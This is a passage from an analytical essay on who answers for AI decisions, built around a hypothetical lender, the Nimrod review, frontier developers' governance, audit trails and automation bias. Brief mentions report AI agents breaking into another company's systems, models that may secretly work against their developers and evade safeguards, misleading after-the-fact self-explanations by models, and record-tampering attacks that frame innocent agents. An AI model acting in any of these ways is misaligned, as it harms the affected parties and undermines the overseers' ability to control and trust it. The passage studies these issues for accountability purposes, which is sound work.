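Some decisions should stay collective. Company law gives certain decisions to the board as a body. The city council's decision to use AI on housing benefit claims is partly political, so there is a good case for the elected councillors to vote on it. A group is also harder to bribe or bully than one person, which matters when the main worry is abuse of power rather than an honest mistake.

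Accuracy is a weaker reason to decide by vote. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But Costa can get the same benefit by asking for the members' votes before she decides. If they all relied on the same faulty test report, neither a vote nor her own decision would correct the error.

A group that does decide can remain answerable if it meets several requirements:

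- It votes on the proposal as a whole as well as on each condition, so that it can't approve something most members oppose.
- The minute records each member's vote and reasons.
- Each member accepts collective accountability in Bovens's sense, even for decisions they voted against, or else resigns.
- A named person can stop the system between meetings, and must then explain the stop to the group.

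The third requirement is the most demanding. A company could fairly expect a board of seven directors who chose to serve to meet it, but could hardly expect the same of twenty employees whose managers sent them to an AI committee.

### The Nimrod safety case

An organisation can also replace the decision-maker with a document. On 2 September 2006 the RAF lost a Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, when it caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, the same kind of document that clinical safety officers approve in the NHS. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the safety case, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

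The review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave, who traced this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave judged that if they had prepared it carefully, they would have found and dealt with the fire risks, and the RAF would not have lost XV230.

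He had the advantage of knowing that there had been a fire, and a careful safety case might still have missed some other danger. But this one also contained many errors that a reader could have found without hindsight. Three organisations had helped produce it or advised on it, and each may have taken the others' involvement as a sign that someone else had looked closely.

In a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the faults of the military's safety cases, which he said had created a culture of "paper safety". Many of them could occur in the file on an AI system:

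| Fault in the military's safety cases | What it might look like at the lender |
|---|---|
| They assumed in advance that the aircraft was safe. | The file calls the model low-risk because few people complained about the previous version. |
| The people who operated the aircraft had little say. | No underwriter or customer service worker contributed. |
| The military routinely outsourced them to industry. | The supplier wrote the risk assessment, and the lender added its own logo. |
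| They were so long that readers missed what mattered. | The file describes 90 risks, with half a page for each. |
| Audits covered only the process. | A reviewer confirmed that every section was complete but never tested the model. |
| They became "shelf-ware". | Nobody has opened the file since launch, although the supplier has released nine versions. |

Two further questions help show whether a document records anyone's judgement: what finding would have led its authors to recommend against the system, and what did they change in the system because of their work? If they can't answer the first question and changed nothing, they probably wrote the document to support a decision that someone had already made, though a careful review of a sound system might also change nothing.

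In December 2009, Haddon-Cave welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including an independent military airworthiness authority, a new approach to safety cases and a new structure of duty holders. Duty holders are named people, usually serving officers, who answer personally for the risk to life from the flying under their command. The military kept its safety cases, but the duty holder now has to decide whether the argument in a safety case is strong enough to justify flying.

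Because these reforms came at the same time, we can't tell from later accident figures what naming the duty holders achieved on its own. Naming a duty holder gives one person a strong reason to read a document critically and the authority to keep the aircraft on the ground if it is unconvincing, but it doesn't make the document more accurate.

### What auditors can verify

The accounting scholar Michael Power offered a broader explanation of why organisations produce documents like the Nimrod safety case. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argued that the spread of auditing in Britain had shifted auditors toward checking an organisation's controls instead of the work those controls were supposed to improve. This happened because the quality of teaching, medical care or safety is hard to define and expensive to inspect, while it is much easier to check that an organisation has a system for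 managing quality and keeps records of using it.

Organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. They write procedures, collect signatures and file reports because auditors will ask for them. This paperwork can take time away from the real work or become a separate activity with little effect on it. Either way, a clean audit reassures people who may not realise how little the auditor examined. When something then goes wrong, people often demand more auditing.

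At the lender, an auditor could confirm that the credit analysts had produced a monthly report on the model, that Costa had signed it and that the secretary had filed it, even while the model was reading self-employed applicants' income as zero. An auditor who picked 20 applications at random and compared the model's income figures with the applicants' documents would very probably have found the fault, because 12% of applicants were self-employed and a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 92% of the time.

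An auditor can't always wait for outcomes. A bad loan may take three years to default, and most aircraft with a dangerous fault land safely. Checking procedures also finds real problems, such as a missing validation report. But an auditor can often repeat a small part of the work, as with the sample of 20, which takes longer than checking signatures but far less time than waiting for loans to default.

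### Who decides at frontier AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models combine safety committees, written frameworks and outside auditors. Their published documents vary in how clearly they identify the person who decides to release a model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is fairly clear about who decides. It covers models that might contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The leadership can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

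This is close to the arrangement recommended for Costa, with an advisory committee, one decider and a forum that can overrule them. But the leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so a member who objects too often might not be reappointed. The appendix that sets out these roles has no rule about recording dissent or rejected advice. When the chief executive designates someone else, outsiders would need to know who that is.

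OpenAI has also changed who oversees its safety decisions. When its board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the members included Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024), so he would have been helping to review his own decisions. After a 90-day review, the committee recommended independent governance for safety and security, and OpenAI adopted the recommendation.

OpenAI was changing its arrangements again in 2026. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework after its AI agents broke into another company's systems. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* stated that determinations "may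 be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 framework had made the group responsible for reviewing every deployment covered by the framework. The word "may" could mean that the leadership now chooses whether to seek the group's advice.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 version, since rewritten, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to deploy a model. If they decided to deploy it, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before doing so. Two people who decide together can both be answerable if either can refuse, because a forum can then ask each why they agreed. If the chief executive can overrule the officer, the officer is an adviser, and the record should list the officer as one.

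The trust is an unusual forum because it can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board, as CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports. It could therefore replace directors who failed to question the chief executive, a strong but slow consequence. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects Anthropic's planned stock market listing to put increasing pressure on this structure.

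The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts. The board or one of its committees oversees the risks, and executives own them. Another executive, who does not run research or product development, supports and monitors the work. Internal or external auditors provide assurance. This is essentially the three lines model with the board added. The code gives ownership to executives rather than a safety committee, but it seems to let several executives share it, so a company can sign the code without deciding which of them approves a release.

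The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, focuses on checking companies' controls. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers: controls on the company's models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that checks whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. None of the layers identifies who decides to release a model, so a company could comply fully while leaving that unclear. The board committee could still be a useful forum if it can summon the person who made the decision as well as read the auditor's report.

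Power's argument applies to the third layer. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't specify a single testing method, so an auditor could satisfy it by confirming that monitoring procedures exist. OpenAI's first agreements under the accord go further. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company will give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether the models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and will test whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this rather than just confirm that the safeguards exist.

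Under the accord, the evaluators can report a problem, but the board committee must make sure the company fixes it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027.

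## Keeping records that link an output to a person

A board committee or regulator that wants to question someone about an AI system's output first has to find the right person. By then the supplier may have replaced the model several times, and the person who approved it may have left, so the search depends on records made at the time.

### From a refused loan to a name

Suppose that on 14 July 2025 the lender's model refuses a self-employed applicant who asked for £9,000. Maria Costa had approved version 3.2 for such loans from 1 June, on the condition that an underwriter check every self-employed applicant it refused. The applicant complains on 12 May 2026, and an investigator working for the board risk committee traces the refusal through these records:

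| Field | Sample entry | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Output identifier and time | Decision 48213: refused, 14 July 2025, 09:12 | Which output the complaint is about |
| Model version | Lending model 3.2 | Which model produced it |
| Instructions and settings | Document-reading instructions, no. 14; refuse below a score of 610 | What the lender had told the model to do |
| Input reference | Application file 90377, as it stood at 09:10 | What information the model received |
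| Human edits | Underwriter 17 checked the income on 15 July and kept the refusal | Whether a person confirmed or changed the output |
| Deployment identifier | PL-2: personal loans up to £15,000, website | Where and for what purpose the lender was using the model |
| Approval record | AP-31: Maria Costa approved version 3.2 for PL-2 on 29 May, from 1 June to 30 November 2025 | Who allowed this use, and on what conditions |
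| Role register | Director of lending: Maria Costa; Daniel Webb covering from 7 to 18 July | Who had authority over the model on a given day |

The investigator starts with the decision number on the refusal letter. She uses it to find the model version and the deployment, then looks for an approval that covered both on 14 July. She finds AP-31 and checks its conditions. The loan was under £15,000, the date fell within the approved period, and an underwriter had checked the refusal. She learns from the register that Costa was director of lending when she signed, and that Webb could have stopped the model on the day of the refusal.

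Even the fields that look redundant are needed. The lender might also use version 3.2 for car loans, a use Costa never approved, so the version number alone wouldn't lead to the right approval. If someone raised the cut-off score from 610 to 640, the lender would refuse more people even though the version hadn't changed. The input reference has to point to the file as it stood that morning, because the applicant may have corrected her income since. The supplier may hold some of the records, such as the document-reading instructions.

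A trace can also end without a name. If the applicant had asked for £18,000, the investigator would have found that nobody had approved the lender's use of the model for that amount. She would then look for whoever changed the limit on the deployment.

An August 2026 opinion piece on the news site Observer warns that a language model's answer to why it did something is a plausible explanation generated afterwards, which may misrepresent what drove the output. The piece instead recommends recording what the customer asked, what data the system retrieved, what it sent and what actions it took.

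### Why the register needs dates

Costa left the lender on 31 March 2026, Webb stood in for a month, and a new director, Joan Fletcher, started on 1 May. The register for that job looks like this:

| Holder | From | To | Authority over the lending model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Costa | 3 February 2025 | 31 March 2026 | Approve and stop |
| Daniel Webb, covering leave | 7 July 2025 | 18 July 2025 | Stop |
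| Daniel Webb, acting director | 1 April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | Approve and stop |
| Joan Fletcher | 1 May 2026 | | Approve and stop |

If the lender kept only a current organisation chart, the investigator would go to Fletcher, who had been in the job for 11 days when the complaint arrived and had no part in approving version 3.2. Fletcher has to explain what the lender will do now, such as whether it will reconsider the application. Only Costa can explain why she thought in May 2025 that the model was ready, and only Webb can say what he knew about it in the week of the refusal.

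AP-31 contains Costa's name, but many approval systems store only a job title or a shared login such as "lending director". Anyone who looks up such an entry in an undated chart will find whoever has the job today. The lender should therefore never overwrite a row in the register. When someone leaves, it should fill in the end date and add a row for the successor.

The register should also show when someone entered each row. If the lender added Webb's July cover to the register on 20 May 2026, eight days after the complaint, the investigator has reason to ask whether IT operations would have followed his instructions in July. She can rely on that entry date only if nobody can change it undetected.

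### Hash chains

Linking the entries with a hash function is a common way to make changes detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, but changing one letter gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64-character fingerprints.

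In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ record(i))

Here record(i) is the text of entry number i, h(i) is its fingerprint, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so h(0) is a fixed starting value. In the following example the fingerprints are invented and have only four characters:

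| Entry | Record | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after someone alters entry 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maria Costa approves version 3.2 | 7c1e | e3a8 |
| 2 | IT operations puts version 3.2 into use | b204 | 41d7 |
| 3 | Version 3.2 refuses decision 48213 | 09fa | c65b |

Suppose someone replaces "Maria Costa" in entry 1 with "AI Governance Committee". An auditor who recalculates the chain gets e3a8 for the first entry, but the file still contains 7c1e, so the auditor knows someone changed the record. The fingerprints for the unchanged second and third entries also come out different, because each calculation includes the previous result.

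Someone who can rewrite the entire file can get around this by storing the three new fingerprints too. They could also delete entry 3, and the remaining two entries would still form a valid chain. The lender can guard against both by sending the latest fingerprint to its external auditor every evening. An auditor who had received 09fa would notice that the chain now ended in c65b after the rewrite, or in b204 after the deletion.

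Even a chain with an outside copy proves only that nobody has altered the entries since the auditor received the fingerprint. It doesn't prove that the entries were true or that the record is complete. If Costa's assistant had logged in as Costa and approved the model, the false approval would still have a valid fingerprint. If the sales director telephoned IT operations to have the cut-off raised and nobody wrote it down, the chain would have no visible gap.

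To find missing or false entries, the lender has to compare the log with something outside it. If it sent 110 refusal letters on a day when the log contains 104 refusals, at least six decisions went unrecorded. It can also compare the settings in the log with those on the machine that runs the model.

### A design that records approvals

Engineering tools already log a lot about AI models, such as the data and settings for each training run, but they often omit who approved a change and why. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose putting both kinds of information in one chronological record. Their design has three layers:

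1. Capture. Small programs attached to existing tools record technical events, such as the end of a test or a change of settings. People record three kinds of decision: approvals, waivers of a normal control, and attestations, for example that the company has a licence for its data.
2. Store. A hash chain links the events. Organisations that want more protection can add digital signatures or register fingerprints with an outside service.
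3. Use. An auditor can check the chain, list everything that happened to one model or deployment in order, and export part of the record for an investigation.

Every event has the same core fields, including a time, an actor, an event type and identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. A decision also has an owner, a rationale, any constraints and references to the supporting documents. An industry could add its own rules to this format, such as requiring an approval before any deployment. A program could then search for unapproved deployments.

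Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the design with a hypothetical bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its advice, and the bank's underwriters later tell him that the mortgage it recommended is unsuitable. Investigators could use the audit trail to establish which version of the chatbot he had used, what instructions it had, when the bank extended it to his group of customers, and who authorised that. They would still have to interview staff and analyse other logs to find out why the chatbot gave him bad advice.

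They also built part of the design as a small open-source program. It records training and test events automatically and stores fingerprints of the questions and answers that pass through a running system, with an optional short preview. Staff who don't write code can enter approvals by answering prompts. A checking function recalculates the chain and reports the first entry that doesn't match. The program shows that engineers can build such a record without much new code.

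Everything beyond that is a proposal. Ojewale and colleagues describe the extra computation as modest but publish no measurements of it, and they didn't test whether the trail helps investigators find the right person faster. They call for field experiments on whether such a record changes how people behave. The program also keeps its chain in an ordinary unsigned file, so anyone who can rewrite the file could recalculate every fingerprint.

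The design makes it easy to name the owner of a decision, but it doesn't ensure that the owner is a person. In the bank example, a model risk committee approves the original model and the training data. A lender could also type "AI Governance Committee" into the owner field, and the chain would store that entry. To prevent this, the lender could have the program accept only people the dated register lists as authorized to approve that use on that day.

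### Working out causes after an incident

Even a complete trail does not show which of several contributions caused the harm. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) try to calculate this for groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors that send one another instructions. Each participant signs its messages with a secret digital key, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect it intends. At regular intervals, a recorder combines the new messages into one digital fingerprint and adds it to a chain. The machine's manufacturer, factory operator, insurer and regulator can each keep a copy of the fingerprint.

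After an incident, Audita works through the evidence in this order:

1. It traces the harm back through the signed messages that led to it.
2. It discards commands whose effects never reached the harm, such as an order to a robot that had already been locked.
3. It looks for the smallest set of messages that would have had to be different to prevent the harm, and gives each participant a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1.
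4. It reruns the events with those messages changed, to confirm that the harm would not have occurred.
5. It checks whether each participant broke a duty that the operator had registered in advance. It finds a participant culpable only if that participant broke a duty and also contributed to the harm.

The degree of responsibility is 1/(|X| + |W|). X is the set of messages that would have had to change to prevent the harm, and W is the set of other messages that the calculation must hold fixed for that change to make a difference. If one command caused the harm alone, X contains one message, W is empty and the degree is 1. If two robots each received a command that was enough to injure a worker, changing one command would not have saved him. X then contains both commands, and each gets a degree of 1/2. The degrees need not add up to 1, because two participants may each have been able to prevent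 the harm alone. A missing message, such as a stop order that a supervisor should have given, can also count.

In the first test, language models worked in teams on school mathematics problems, with some faults added on purpose. Several models solved each problem and another, the aggregator, combined their answers. Du and Chen measured the total gap between the responsibility that each method assigned and the responsibility they had established as correct:

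| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Change one message at a time and see whether the failure disappears | 0.408 |
| Audita without registered duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values, which average a participant's effect over all combinations of participants | 0.223 |
| Audita, with the correct answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

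The advantage over the language model is large, but the advantage over Shapley values is smaller and less certain. Shapley values did better with the smallest of the three models tested. In 138 of 145 failures, a model that got the problem wrong shared responsibility with the aggregator that should have caught the mistake, so naming only one would have missed the other.

Much of Audita's advantage comes from the registered duties, which Du and Chen also used to define the correct answer. When they changed the standard of duty but not the facts, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. Whoever writes the duties therefore has a lot of influence over who is found culpable. If a factory registered no duty for supervisors to stop a malfunctioning robot, a supervisor who watched it and did nothing would not have breached any duty.

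The second test used more than 1,000 simulated factory incidents, based on patterns in 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita assigned responsibility exactly right in every pattern tested. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, it blamed no one, whereas the language model named a culprit every time, even though its instructions allowed it to answer "none". This is a reason for caution about having a chatbot read an organisation's logs and decide who was to blame, though the model dates from 2024 and newer ones may do better. The results are good evidence that Audita's calculation works when a simulator can replay events exactly, but Du and Chen haven't tried it on physical robots or on systems in commercial use.

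Du and Chen also attacked the record. Forged messages had no effect on Audita because they lacked valid signatures, but in an unsigned copy of the same record they framed an innocent participant in all 450 attempts. Participants with valid keys were a harder problem, and in 600 trials they made an innocent participant an actual cause of the harm. Audita listed the victim as involved but never as culpable, and it identified the attacker each time. They also prove that a participant who keeps to its registered duties can't be found culpable, as long as nobody steals its key.

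That protection means Audita can miss a harmful mistake. In the earlier example, a payslip reader's mistake about annual income led the lending model to refuse an applicant. The lending model would be involved but not culpable. The payslip reader would be culpable if it had broken a registered rule about annual income. But if it had followed every rule and misread a blurred figure, Audita would find no breach by anyone. Du and Chen prove that a method using only the record will miss some harmful mistakes if it clears everyone who kept to the rules.

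Audita has practical limits too:

- It can't see influence outside the recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination elsewhere, some responsibility disappeared from the results, though Audita didn't shift it onto anyone else.
- The calculation doubles with each additional possible cause. About eight took one second, so at that rate 20 would take more than an hour.
- It needs an event with a definite time, such as a collision. It wouldn't suit a lending model that becomes slightly harsher every month.
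- It needs to rerun events. On 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version identified the responsible agent 41% of the time, no better than a language model reading the same logs.

Even a perfect result would usually identify a software agent or a supervisor present at the time, not the person who decided to deploy the agent. An investigator would still need the approval record, the register, and a record of who gave the agent its key. Du and Chen present their verdicts as evidence for people and courts to consider, not as decisions about liability.

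### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems require much less than either design. *Article 12*, on the European Commission's site, requires that a system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. These records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system after its release. Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Paragraph 6 of *Article 26*, also on the Commission's site, sets a matching rule for deployers.

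For a credit model, a log like this might be enough for Article 12:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 July, 09:12:41 | Model 3.2 opened application 90377 |
| 14 July, 09:12:42 | Warning: income far below the usual range |
| 14 July, 09:12:43 | Score 571, refused |
| 14 July, 09:12:44 | Result sent to customer service |

An engineer could use the log to find a fault in how the model reads incomes, which is the kind of monitoring Article 12 is meant to support. But the log contains no names, so nobody could learn from it who approved the model or who could have stopped it. Article 12 requires logs to identify individuals only for certain systems that recognise people from biometric data such as faces. Even then, the log must identify the people who verified a match, but not whoever decided to use the system.

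Article 26 of the Act comes closer, because it requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of this. It says better proof would include the reviewer's name, what they have authority to decide, what should prompt them to intervene, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. A deployer with all of that would have good records about its reviewers, but might still have no record of who approved the system's use.

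The 2026 amending law that postponed these duties could also narrow them for AI built into products. The official text on EUR-Lex lets the European Commission limit specific requirements, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where product safety law already protects people equally well. The change doesn't cover stand-alone systems such as credit scoring.

The applicant in the example complained ten months after her refusal, so a deployer that kept its logs only for the six-month minimum could already have deleted the first record in the trace. The PRA's fine for TSB's Carlos Abarca came even later, five years after the bank's failed migration. Financial institutions have to keep these logs as part of their records under financial services law, which may require a longer period. Approval records and the register are small and contain little about customers, so other deployers could reasonably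 keep them for many years even if they delete the logs of individual outputs much sooner.

### What logging costs

For a system like the lender's, storage is the smallest problem. If each of its 120,000 decisions a year produced 20 kilobytes of records, they would total 2.4 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. Copies of every payslip and tax return might bring the total to several hundred gigabytes, still a minor expense. But systems with many components that each log every step can produce millions of records, and Ojewale and colleagues expect organisations to need software that summarises them and picks out anomalies.

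Reading the records takes more work than storing them. Someone who spent one minute on each of the lender's 330 daily decisions would need five and a half hours to read them. The Observer piece suggests that one person can read the output of five AI agents but only samples from 30, and that nobody reads everything from 300. A company with hundreds of agents will probably open most of its logs only after something has gone wrong.

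Personal data is a harder problem, because a good trace includes the information the model had about the applicant. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording information about an event in preference to its full text, and storing fingerprints that point to better-protected files. But a fingerprint hides little when the original has few possible values. A century contains only about 36,500 dates of birth, so anyone could calculate the fingerprint of every date and see which one matches. Adding a long secret random value to the date before calculating the fingerprint prevents this.

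Hash chains also make deletion awkward, because erasing an applicant's details from an entry would break the chain. The lender can avoid this by keeping the details in a separate file and putting only a fingerprint of them, made with a secret value, in the chain. If it later has to erase the details, it can delete the file and the secret value, and the chain will still be valid. The investigator would still know that the model had refused someone and who had approved the model, but could no longer check what the model had read.

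Logs can expose staff as well. The "human edits" field shows that underwriter 17 checked an income on 15 July, and with exact times it would also show how long the check took. A manager could use thousands of these entries to rank underwriters by speed, and the underwriters might respond by confirming refusals quickly. The record of human checks would then look complete while the checks got worse. Article 26 of the Act requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them at work, but it doesn't specifically require employers to explain what the logs contain about each worker.

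The lender could identify underwriters by code number, let only investigators look up the names, and log each lookup. Costa's name doesn't need the same protection, because answering for the model is part of her job. But a director who dislikes being on record can make decisions by telephone, just as some of the responsibility in Du and Chen's test disappeared when coordination moved off the recorded channel. IT operations can make this harder by refusing to change the model without a written entry.

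Finally, some outputs can't be reproduced exactly. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Switching off the randomness may not be enough when a supplier runs the model. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and Du and Chen note that processing several requests together changes the order of the calculations and therefore the rounding. A tiny difference can change which word the model chooses when two are almost equally likely. To get exact replays, Du and Chen had to run requests one at a time on an otherwise idle machine, which a supplier with many customers is unlikely to do.

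The lender should therefore save the output and not rely on being able to generate it again. It can still rerun the model to learn whether the refusal was typical. If the same model refuses the same application in 190 of 200 runs, the true refusal rate is probably between about 91% and 97%, so the original refusal was typical. If it refuses in only 100 of 200, the applicant lost her loan on something like a coin toss, and Costa would have to explain why she approved a model that varied so much. The investigator can find Costa without rerunning the model, since her name comes from the approval record and the register.

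## People who review individual outputs

Underwriter 17, who had checked the applicant's income and let the refusal stand, was the only person recorded in the log of the refused £9,000 loan. An investigator with only that log would have traced the decision no further. Reviewers appear in the record of each output because they handle it directly, while the people who chose the system and set the reviewers' workload are recorded elsewhere, if at all.

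The law gives organisations another reason to have a person review outputs. The EU's data protection regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", so adding a reviewer can make a use permissible. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Canada, for example, required a human to make the final decision when federal agencies used high-risk systems. Green found that such policies seldom cited evidence that people can oversee algorithms, and that most of the research suggested they can't do so reliably. He also argued that the policies let agencies and vendors shift accountability to low-level staff.

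Green wrote his review before chatbots came into wide use, and it is mostly about risk scores in courts and welfare offices. Although the review is now dated, his question about reviewers' abilities is still the right one to start with.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. It leads people to miss problems because the system didn't flag them (omission errors) and to follow the system's wrong advice even when better information is available (commission errors).

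Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to follow a moving target, watch gauges and track their position on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
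| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | No instructions to follow |
| Correct responses overall, out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, and 23% followed every one. Students with the aid still did better overall because the aid was usually right. A lender could likewise be justified in using a model whose mistakes its underwriters often miss, but it would be wrong to count those underwriters as strong protection against the mistakes.

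The students followed the aid even though they didn't think it was infallible. On average, they guessed it was about 81% reliable, when it was actually 94% reliable. This suggests that warning reviewers that the system makes errors may not solve the problem.

Students using a simulator may be more prone to automation bias than professionals doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and where such experts did show bias, it was much weaker. An experienced underwriter can therefore probably do better than Skitka's students, at least with enough time and a reason to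 check the output.

Recent experiments with AI suggest that the design of the task matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. If an underwriter can confirm a refusal with one click but must fill in a form to reverse it, more wrong refusals are likely to go uncorrected.

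*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification themselves, then saw an AI recommendation and could change their answer. They switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of cases in one group and 9.0% in the other. The tasks and measures differ too much to compare these rates directly with the 65% in Skitka's simulator. The rates may be low partly because people who have already committed to an answer are harder to mislead. A lender could try having underwriters work out an applicant's income before they see the model's figure. The experiment measured only commission errors, so it provides little evidence about whether people catch problems the AI fails to mention.

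### Whether accountability makes reviewers more careful

Reviewers may be more careful when they have to justify their decisions. In a 2000 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, according to RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025). Training looks less dependable. RAND also describes a health care study in which people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much, and more than novices or experts did.

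The effect of accountability seems to depend a good deal on what the reviewer is accountable for. Many employers measure reviewers by cases closed per hour, which makes them accountable for speed. I would not expect that to have the same effect as accountability for accuracy, and it could easily have the opposite effect.

The result also didn't fully carry over to professionals. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights, telling them that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable, so this doesn't prove that the feeling caused the checking. But the study suggests that labelling an underwriter "accountable" on a chart won't achieve much by itself.

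### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras.

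According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it to leave emergency braking to the driver and had switched off the braking system that Volvo built into the car. The driver was looking down towards her phone until about one second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

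The NTSB gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency at Uber's self-driving unit had contributed, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It called long periods of distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut back to one safety driver per car less than five months before the crash, and that the unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan.

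Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Madeleine Elish (2019) discussed the crash in *Moral Crumple Zones* while the driver's case was still open. She compared people in such positions to the part of a car that crumples in a collision, and stressed that they are blamed for the failures of systems they have little control over. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology by making it look faultless. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief had said that Uber was probably not at fault and had declined to rule out charges against the driver.

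Elish doesn't think operators get the blame after every failure. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to its manufacturer rather than the technicians, who couldn't have known that the machine had malfunctioned. Investigators had also worked out the cause by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose. An organisation that names a culprit on the day a failure makes the news hasn't had time to do the same.

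The Tempe crash is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it, so it was fair to hold the operator responsible for looking at her phone. But Uber had relied on one person to stay alert through hours in which the car usually needed no help, and had removed the automatic braking that might have made up for a lapse. Individual managers made those choices, but the criminal case was only against the operator.

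### Five minutes for each decision

The lender's underwriters normally see only referred and disputed cases. Suppose that after the fault with self-employed incomes, the board wants a person to confirm every decision, and the lender assigns six reviewers. Each works 220 days a year and spends 450 minutes a day on reviews:

6 × 220 × 450 = 594,000 minutes a year

That leaves 4.95 minutes for each of the 120,000 decisions. If the number of applications grows fivefold and the team stays the same size, it leaves 59 seconds. Both figures are overestimates because they assume that reviewers spend all 450 minutes of a seven-and-a-half-hour day on reviews, with no meetings, phone calls or computer delays.

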